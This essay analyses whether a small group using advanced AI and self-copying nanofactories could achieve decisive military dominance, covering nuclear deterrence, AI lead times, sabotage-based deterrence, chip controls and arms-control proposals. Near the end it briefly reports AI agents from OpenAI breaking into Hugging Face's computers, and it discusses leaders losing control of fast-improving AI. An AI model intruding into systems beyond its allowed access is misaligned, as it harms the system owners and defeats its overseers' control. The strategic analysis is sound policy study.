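The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He says an attacker would need either a disarming strike or an almost perfect defence, and he expects AI to deliver neither. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, which would require thousands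 of uncertain steps. He doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance that they would all succeed.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy says that seawater blocks nearly all the radiation that radar uses, so navies depend mainly on sound. Submarines are very quiet, the ocean is noisy and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Some nuclear-powered submarines have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors. Pimpale suggests that satellites might also detect some submarines, but he accepts that they would reveal positions only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to keep following the submarines.

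Mobile launchers are more vulnerable to AI because finding them is largely a matter of recognising patterns in huge collections of images. Winter-Levy thinks that AI could reduce the search area dramatically. The area depends on how far a launcher may have moved since someone last saw it:

largest search area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

Checking ten times as often makes the area a vehicle could reach between checks 100 times smaller, while a vehicle that drives twice as fast makes it four times larger. Roads and terrain also reduce the area. Under this formula, a searcher who can watch continuously has the advantage, but the defending state can respond with decoys, nets and tunnels, none of which requires advanced AI.

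AI could also improve the decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence survive. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the same phrase for a possible superweapon, which they worry a country could use to hide its intentions and confuse its rivals. Both could be right, because the same deception could help a defender hide its submarines and an attacker hide its preparations. In a disarming strike, though, even a little confusion about where the weapons are helps the defender more.

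Fearon also cites Geist's stronger claim that combining all the sensor data may be impossible in practice, however good the computer. Mathematical results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases, which a useful system may never encounter. But a defending state can deliberately create hard cases, so the claim deserves more weight here than in air traffic control.

Attacks on command networks may be the most plausible route because an attacker might delay or confuse the order to retaliate without having to find a submarine. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to break into early-warning systems outright, but could reduce confidence in them. Fearon replies that states can keep the most important systems disconnected from outside networks and that a disabled network could soon recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their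 leaders. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia reportedly keeps a Soviet-era system that can pass launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership.

Perfect planning would not remove the risk either. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant, but it would have failed if the Allies had recognised it sooner. AI might have identified the plan as the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. Fearon gives the extreme case of a general who chooses a route by tossing a coin in private. However intelligent the attacker is, it can't predict the route without knowing how the coin landed.

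Fearon's case is strongest against the specific methods that people have proposed and much weaker against unknown ones. His opponents can always answer that superintelligence might find a method nobody has imagined. He objects that meaningful discussion about policy is impossible if any capability consistent with the laws of physics is allowed. This is fair, but it doesn't rule out such methods. A group planning an attack would also need a specific method, though, and good reason to trust it.

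Lalwani suggests that if an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, a president might doubt the system, or believe it and still refuse to risk the country by acting on it. Gubrud likewise doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, even with very refined nanotechnology. He expected most democratic leaders to be unwilling to fight even a non-nuclear war against a large country that had already lost its nuclear weapons.

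A small group would need no public support, and its members might accept a risk of nuclear retaliation that no elected government would. But their willingness would not make retaliation less likely. If missiles from a surviving submarine destroyed the group's factories and data centres, the group would lose the means to rule even if its members survived.

Without a disarming strike, the group would be bargaining with a state that could still destroy it. Fearon compares non-nuclear conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States'. Its weapons still make an invasion very dangerous, and a hundred times as many drones would not necessarily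 make one safer.

Nuclear weapons protect a state much less well against people inside it than against other states. A government can't deter a coup by threatening its own capital, so a faction that seizes a nuclear-armed state from within doesn't have to overcome that state's nuclear deterrent. The faction would then control the arsenal, but it would still face the deterrent of every other nuclear power.

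### More people able to cause mass harm

Fearon is more worried that AI may give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction they could not otherwise obtain, particularly biological and chemical weapons and perhaps radiological ones. He also expects AI to help them spread distrust, which would make it harder for governments to respond.

Killing many people requires far less of a small group than disarming a state does, and the group wouldn't have to defend territory afterwards. The threat of retaliation is also a poor deterrent if nobody knows who attacked or where they are. To rule the world, the group would have to give up that protection, because a government has offices, factories and forces that others can attack.

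Fearon points out that making and delivering such weapons on a large scale has been hard for groups outside governments, and that it gives authorities a better chance of noticing them. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI. Neither is very reassuring if automated production later removes the practical work. Fearon hopes that rival states will cooperate to limit the spread of these weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, but he thinks the civilian value of biotechnology will make monitoring much harder.

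### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world lasted 1,505 days, about 25 times as long as the sixty-day lead in the earlier examples.

The figures below come from stockpile data that the US government has since declassified.

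| Year | American bombs in the stockpile | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | The Soviet Union refuses an American plan for international control |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists tighten their hold on Poland and Hungary |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists take over Czechoslovakia, and the Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends, and the Soviet Union tests a bomb |

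For most of this period, the United States had a bomb design but very few bombs and few aircraft that could carry them. Teams needed days to assemble each bomb. In 1947, President Truman learned that the country had far fewer usable weapons than he had assumed.

By 1949 the arsenal was much larger. The Harmon report, completed that May by a committee of American officers, examined a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. The officers estimated that if the bombs reached their targets, the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. They did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

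In 1949 the United States had an advantage of about 170 to 1 over the Soviet Union in nuclear bombs, yet it could not dictate to the Soviet government. That advantage was somewhat wider than the 128-to-1 advantage in factories that a week's lead would give if the number of factories doubled daily. The Soviet Union had no way to retaliate against American cities, but its army could threaten America's allies, and that was enough to make an American victory uncertain.

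American leaders also chose not to try. Winter-Levy says that they doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and that they didn't want another war or the reputation of an aggressor. These reasons are hard to separate from the military ones. A government that expected an easy victory might have overcome its scruples more easily, so the monopoly doesn't prove that leaders will show restraint when a weapon is more effective.

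A self-copying factory would have removed the shortage of bombs, but not the need for trained crews, target information and a plan for what to do afterwards. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weaker evidence about mature nanofactories than about ordinary weapons. But using a lead decisively would be harder today in one respect, because the United States did not then face a rival that could destroy its cities.

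It also shows how badly a leader can misjudge its own lead. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Modern War Institute's article describes how American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test that August in paper filters. Some senior officials still resisted the conclusion that the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw further evidence. An AI project that reached a dangerous level of capability would leave no such traces, so a group could believe it still had months left when a rival had already caught up.

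Even a longer nuclear monopoly might not have produced dominance. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

### How long an AI lead lasts

In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese AI models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Its October 2025 estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was about three months. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months for open models at the end of 2025.

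These figures are only roughly consistent, because many of the best open models are Chinese and should be at least as far behind as Chinese models in general. Estimates of the gap depend on which tests researchers use and which models they count. They all leave out unreleased systems, and a follower may look closer than it is because it has trained its models to do well on public tests.

Individual companies can catch up quickly. OpenAI previewed its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open model about four months later, in January 2025. Four months would be a long lead for a group with a self-copying factory, but very little time to build a missile defence.

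Aschenbrenner's own comparison suggests how much faster military research would have to become. He imagined superintelligence compressing a century of military technology into less than a decade, a rate a little over ten times the normal one. At ten times the normal rate,

technological advantage = lead × rate of progress = 7 months × 10 = about 6 years

That is well short of the twenty to thirty years he credited to the coalition in the Gulf War. A two-year lead would give a twenty-year advantage at that rate, which fits his main claim, but none of the published estimates puts a rival's average lag close to two years. For a seven-month lead to give a twenty-year advantage, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual, and the leader would also have to build and deploy the results in those seven months.

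*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why a small lead may not be enough. If AI improves in many small steps, a system at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have only a slight advantage over one at level 29. The leader would then need to be many levels ahead, whereas people often imagine that AI will cross some threshold and suddenly be able to defeat anyone who has not crossed it.

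They also think rivals would have several ways to stay close. Copying an advance may cost less than making it, and a follower can train its own model on answers from the leader's model. States could also steal the model itself. They report that AI companies are generally believed to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Aschenbrenner also thought China would steal American companies' most important work unless the companies greatly improved their security. This risk undermines his prediction of a long American lead.

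A small, secretive group might be harder to steal from than a large company because fewer people would know where its systems were, but it would also have fewer specialists to protect them.

The best reason to think that a lead of months could become decisive is that faster AI research could widen the gap in capability. At the 1.9-fold pace that METR found for Anthropic's models, a seven-month lead would contain about thirteen months of progress at the old rate. The follower might still reach each level of capability seven months after the leader, but the leader would be further ahead at any given moment. If AI sped up research fifty times, the same lead would contain almost thirty years of progress at the old rate.

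A decisive lead depends on the follower not getting the same acceleration soon enough, and on research continuing to speed up instead of running into diminishing returns. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, research would not yet keep speeding up by itself. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces would still need time to test new technology, change their plans and train people to use it. A small group might do some of this faster because it has less bureaucracy, but it would start with fewer sensors, missiles and launch sites.

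Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even a very rapid improvement in AI might not give anyone a decisive advantage, because the people in charge could lose control of it. The gap could still be large, but the leader might not be the one to benefit from it. Losing control is an especially serious risk for a group in a hurry. To gain twenty years of military technology in sixty days, the group would need its AI to make progress about 120 times as fast as usual, and would have to trust a system that had changed completely since anyone last had time to test it.

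## How rivals would respond: arms races, pre-emption and limits

A group gets the full benefit of a sixty-day lead only if its rivals carry on as before. Once they suspect that the group has a self-copying factory, or an AI system that could design weapons for such a factory to make, they may start building their own, steal what they can, attack or try to negotiate. They would have to choose based on their beliefs about the group, which could be badly wrong.

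### Why fast factories make a race unstable

Cold War strategists distinguished two ways a confrontation can be stable. Arms-race stability means neither side gains much by building up faster than the other, and crisis stability means neither side gains much by striking first. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals eventually came fairly close to both. A thousand extra missiles gave neither side an advantage it could use, and neither could expect to prevent retaliation by striking first.

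In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would undermine both kinds of stability. If a country started building later than its rival by the time the manufacturing systems take to copy themselves, it would have about half as many weapons, and he thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Because building up would also be cheap, he doubted that countries would keep their forces at a tiny fraction of what they could afford. Even if one did, its neighbours would have to plan for the arsenal it could have a week later.

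Striking first would pay most where opposing forces mixed, as they would in the oceans and in orbit. Gubrud expected both to fill with small machines, so that each had an enemy nearby. An attacker could order all of its machines to fire at the same moment, before the victim's machines could warn each other. The time available for a warning would also shrink as the forces grew. In a fixed volume of sea or space, the typical distance to the nearest enemy falls with the cube root of the number of machines:

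distance ∝ 1 ÷ ∛(number of machines)

Suppose opposing machines start 100 kilometres apart and their weapons travel one kilometre a second, which gives 100 seconds of warning. If the number of machines doubles every day, after ten days there are about a thousand times as many, opposing machines are only 10 kilometres apart, and the warning time is 10 seconds. Ten days later it is one second. No human commander could make a decision in that time, so each side would have to let software decide whether an attack had begun.

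A simple model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War gives an idea of what surprise might be worth. If two equal forces of 1,000 machines fight, they wipe each other out. If one side destroys half of the other's machines before the fight starts, it wins with

√(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866

machines left. Real battles rarely follow the model closely, but it shows why two evenly matched forces can both be tempted to attack.

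Gubrud was unsure that commanders would stay calm while the machines multiplied, even with nuclear weapons to deter such a war. He also expected that nobody could hide anything as large as a missile submarine once the sea was full of tiny sensors. That would threaten every state that relies on submarines for a second strike, but only after a much larger buildup than a small group could complete during a short lead.

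A small group with no chance of winning a crisis could still start one. If unfamiliar machines appeared in the Pacific, the United States and China might each suspect the other, and neither would have much time to find out that the machines belonged to a group of fifty people.

### Fear of a lead

Gubrud considered it implausible that any country would ever get far enough ahead to disarm all the others. But he thought rivals would fear that one might, and he called this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. A country that knew its technology was slightly worse might start building early and in secret. If others noticed, it might feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. An established power that saw a challenger building quickly might attack for the same reason.

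Countries that were behind could also rely on older weapons. He noted that states had made about 125,000 nuclear weapons since 1945 and could have made several times more. He estimated that a large nuclear power such as China or India could build tens of thousands in about a decade, using only conventional industry. That is far too slow to answer a sixty-day lead, but governments could start before the lead began. If they expected molecular manufacturing in the 2040s, they could begin enlarging their arsenals in the 2030s, and whoever built the first molecular factory would face more warheads than exist today.

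Yudkowsky argued more broadly in his 2008 essay that races become less stable as each competitor takes over more of its own supply chain and research. When a laboratory announces a 50% better battery, little happens at first because someone still has to build a plant to make it. If nanofactories could put the battery into every weapon within minutes, defence ministers would have to work out at once how it changed the balance of power. If the researchers were also software, a small advantage could help produce the next one. For minds running 10,000 times as fast as a human's, a fifty-minute lead would equal almost a year of work at human speed.

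He did not present this as a forecast, and he allowed that such a world might still be stable. His point about production seems right, but his point about research applies less well to physical weapons, because faster thinking does not shorten a thirty-day wear test.

### When a rival would attack first

A preventive attack is one that a state launches to stop a threat before it fully develops. In an invented example, a rival deciding whether to attack believes there is a 30% chance that a group will come to dominate it, and it counts domination as a loss of 100. Attacking now would mean a loss of 20 but remove 80% of the risk.

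expected loss if it waits = 0.30 × 100 = 30

expected loss if it attacks = 20 + (0.20 × 0.30 × 100) = 26

The rival does slightly better by attacking. If it thought the chance of being dominated was only 10%, it would do much better by waiting.

| Chance of being dominated | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 30 | 26 |
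| 50% | 50 | 30 |

The two choices are equally bad when

chance of being dominated = cost of attack ÷ (share of risk removed × loss) = 20 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 25%

The rival's beliefs about AI can push its estimate past that threshold. Suppose it thinks the group would have a 10% chance of dominating it with human engineers alone and a 50% chance with advanced AI. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the group has advanced AI, the overall chance of being dominated is 22%, and it waits. If a leaked document or a boastful interview raises that 30% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 30%, and it attacks, even though the group itself may not have changed. By the rival's own estimate, there is a 70% chance that the group it attacks would never have dominated it.

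How much an attacker would lose depends on who it is. A government that can send police to a building on its own territory might lose 1 instead of 20, and would then have reason to act at a risk of just 1.25%. A foreign government would have to attack another state's territory, and that state may have nuclear weapons. A small group's host country therefore gives it some protection, as long as the host government does not turn against it.

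Waiting also makes an attack less useful. A raid on one factory might remove almost all of the danger if it is the group's only one, but would remove very little if the group has 128. The rival therefore has the strongest reason to attack at the beginning, when it knows least about what the group has.

Real leaders do not calculate like this, and they usually avoid wars they recognise as very risky. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that AI will not necessarily make deterrence fail more often. He thinks stability will depend more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can do. He also suggests that China might choose not to interfere with American projects, because it could let the United States go first, steal the results and put them to better use. He advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate the military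 power of AI, but admits that the American government would struggle to follow this advice because companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to investors.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume, argues that the danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before anyone has artificial general intelligence, when governments cannot see what their rivals have and tend to assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster progress might be safer if governments and companies could follow each other's results. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, in effect replies that speed is the problem, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, as he says they already do.

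Kreps seems right that uncertainty is harmful, since the rival in the example attacks mainly because it can't tell what the group has. But her remedy depends more on openness than on speed. A small group that planned to use its lead would hide its progress, so a faster race would give everyone else less time to discover it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists hope that the temptation to attack a rival's AI project can help restrain states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

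A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project and could escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the superpowers already face these threats from each other, whether or not they admit it. They want governments to make the situation safer by agreeing on which responses would follow which actions, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

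MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the plan depends on states being able to recognise dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but not a new algorithm running inside it. A finished model is a file, so destroying the building where a company trained it may achieve nothing if a copy exists elsewhere.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that deterrence with AI is unlike nuclear deterrence. They fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clarity about the rules. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it has to act beforehand, based on a guess about what a rival's AI will soon be able to do. Rivals would probably also disagree about what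 justifies acting.

A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. That seems too strong, because whether MAIM reaches one depends on how well sabotage works. If sabotage were easy and certain to work, no state would gain by starting a project that its rivals would wreck. If it worked only half the time, a state might well take the chance, and its rivals might respond with larger attacks.

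In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. This is a good argument for hotlines, inspections and remote data centres, which would help even if Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) failed. The case for relying on MAIM itself is weaker, because if states are bound to attack each other's projects, they may do so just as readily after agreeing on rules.

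The proposal is poorly suited to a small group. Such a group cannot threaten a superpower with equal sabotage, so the deterrence would not be mutual. If the group were secretly using an AI company's data centre without the host government's knowledge, a foreign state might attack the company and start a war with a country that had never sought dominance. If the group needed only a nanofactory and a set of stolen designs, states might not know where to strike.

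### Why the case for racing undermines itself

Some people conclude that their own country must build superintelligence first. Their argument usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these premises but argue that they lead to a different conclusion.

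If both are true, a rival that sees the project has good reason to attack it, because losing the race would threaten the rival's existence. The leader could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the rival would not be racing. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the race could be so close that the rival still expected to win, in which case the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Strict security could stop the rival from stealing the work and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

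Katzke and Futerman add that the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would make the AI harder to control. They also argue that an AI system able to defeat every foreign army would let the few people who controlled it defeat any opposition at home. A country that raced to protect its democracy could therefore lose it to the leaders of its own AI project.

They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is better when

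10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above about 11%, so the two states would need very little trust in each other.

That encouraging result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If a state scored racing alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50% sure of the other's restraint before holding back. At 12, it would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman set the score low because a state that wins the race may still lose control of the AI or of its own government. But a faction that hopes to become the government would not count the state's loss of control over its government as a loss, so a small group may want to race even when its state does not.

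In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as the disaster. It therefore builds. Even imperfect inspections could lead it to stop, by the same reasoning, if they brought the 20% below 10%.

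### Where limits could take hold

The best place to apply limits depends on whether the group needs AI. If it does, governments can try to control computing power and access to the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues favour tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and restricting who may use the models' most dangerous abilities. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and running 100,000 AI workers takes a very large number of them.

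Controls on chips would not help much if human engineers can design the weapons or have already done so. Governments would have to control manufacturing equipment and special feedstocks, and protect designs that one insider could steal. Equipment is easier to watch than designs until somebody has a nanofactory that can make all of its own parts. After that, one stolen nanofactory could make more of them, and might make AI chips too. Controls on chips and on equipment would therefore both work best before the first such nanofactory exists.

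Controls on mechanosynthesis equipment would be premature today, however, and would have a less clear target than controls on AI chips. The microscopes used are ordinary research instruments, and restricting them would inconvenience many laboratories to prevent something nobody knows how to do.

**Hardware guarantees.** Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on international uses of the idea, propose adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove how the owner had used the chip, or prevent uses that an agreement prohibits. Countries that did not trust each other could each supply one such processor, and the chip would lock itself if the two disagreed. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and take some apart to look for tampering. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand, then

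chance of catching n altered chips = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of catching somebody who had altered 1,000 chips would be 63%, but with 100 chips it would be less than 10%. Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. A stolen model would still need many chips to design an arsenal, so the system would restrict outsiders' large projects much more than their small ones. It could also restrict a company's leaders if they did not control the rules that the chips enforce.

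Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology suggested something similar for nanofactories in 2003. They wanted an international body to develop the technology first and then distribute factories that would make only approved products. This might work well against outsiders, but it would also give whoever controlled the list of approved products enormous power. A faction inside the body could also try to build an unrestricted factory for itself.

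Outside auditors are most useful against company leaders, who can hide a project from the public more easily than from people who can see their records. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would choose somebody to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

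An auditor with full access could look for unexplained computing use, versions of a model with few safeguards, and signs of hidden loyalties. An executive who wanted to hide these could restrict the auditor's access or leave the accord. The accord also does nothing about outsiders. An overseer appointed by a president would offer little protection against a faction around that president. Auditors who also reported to a legislature or court would be harder for any one group to control.

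If several companies, branches of government or allied states could use the best AI, they could examine each other's plans and prepare defences, and any one group's lead would shrink towards zero. But each new user might steal the model or use it in an attack. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing defensive uses widely and requiring several institutions to approve its use for weapons design. A company's leaders would then be unable to use it to design weapons on their own, unless they secretly kept a second copy of the model.

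The German physicist Jürgen Altmann applied preventive arms control to nanotechnology in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006). Under this approach, governments assess a weapon before anyone deploys it and agree on limits if it would endanger people, international law or military stability. Altmann recommended limits on particular uses, including very small robots and armed vehicles without crews, rather than a ban on all military nanotechnology. States could agree to such limits more easily than to a ban on a whole science, and no state would have to give up weapons it already had.

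Gubrud also thought that governments should agree on limits while they were at peace, because countries tend to withdraw from weak agreements in a crisis. He pointed out that the most threatening part of a nanotechnology arms race would be the sheer mass of weapons, and that countries could allow monitors to confirm that nobody was producing them. The monitors would have to work quickly. If a country can tolerate being outnumbered by at most R to 1, then

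time to detect and respond < replication time × log₂R

A limit of four to one would be reached in two years if factories double yearly, but in only two days if they double daily. Annual inspections could therefore work for robot factories. Nanofactories would need continuous monitoring, and governments would have to agree in advance how to respond to an alarm.

In the chapter by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Kreps and colleagues place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look almost the same and inspectors could not tell them apart without learning valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would mark military AI or run it on separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think that a project to build superintelligence would stand out. That seems doubtful now, because such a project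 would most likely be a company training its next product in a data centre that is already widely known.

A treaty binds a small group only through the laws of the country where the group operates. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires member states to criminalize the activities it bans on their territory. These laws give police a reason to investigate companies and people outside government. They are much less effective against officials who control the police, so another government would have to notice what those officials were doing and be willing to act.

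The United States and China have no treaty on any of this, but they have agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

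The incident channel could be valuable even without limits on weapons. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in July, the American government could quickly tell China that it had not ordered an attack. It might also warn China about a faction it was trying to stop. But China might not believe the warning, because a government that was planning an attack would say the same thing.

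### Which technology should come first

The order in which two dangerous technologies arrive might matter as much as the limits on either. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that once they had survived them, superintelligence could help them handle the dangers of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not provide the same help with superintelligence.

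Let n be the chance that nanotechnology causes a catastrophe if it comes first, and a the chance that superintelligence does. Bostrom's argument assumes that a superintelligence which goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology, so

superintelligence first: total risk = a

nanotechnology first: total risk = n + (1 − n) × a

If n is 10% and a is 20%, the total risk is 20% with superintelligence first and 28% with nanotechnology first.

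The usual reply is that *a* may fall if people have longer to learn how to control AI. If waiting reduced it from 20% to 10%, the total with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly better than hurrying. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggests that *a* could rise instead, because he expected nanotechnology to produce computers powerful enough for somebody to build a dangerous AI by brute force, without understanding it. If that raised *a* to 40%, the total would be 46%.

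Gubrud had already given a different reason to want nanotechnology early. If assemblers arrived before advanced AI, people might have time to get used to factories that copy themselves. If they arrived after it, the transition from the first breakthrough to full deployment would probably be too fast to control. He thought the worst case might be for both to arrive together, or for nanotechnology to arrive second. Bostrom could answer that a superintelligence would manage this transition much better than people, but this answer assumes the superintelligence would be working for everyone.

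Bostrom's argument also depends on timing. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He considered deliberate misuse of it almost certain and wanted superintelligence to come first, and the institute that became MIRI was founded in 2000 to build superintelligence. No nanofactory existed in 2010, and by 2026 the leading laboratory had placed eighteen carbon atoms. By 2023, as MIRI recounts, Yudkowsky was instead calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wanted its members to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

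The failed forecast shows how harmful it could be to act on Bostrom's order, though it does not prove the order wrong. If the institute had brought about superintelligence by 2010, the world would have faced its risks early to escape a danger that was still decades away. Anyone who wants to speed up AI now because a rival might soon have molecular manufacturing could make the same mistake.

AI is now far ahead, so Bostrom's order seems likely whether or not anyone chooses it. That order is better for a small group, because its AI could have weapon designs ready before the first factory ran. The danger would be much smaller if many governments and companies had equally good AI by then, since they could have prepared their own designs and defences.
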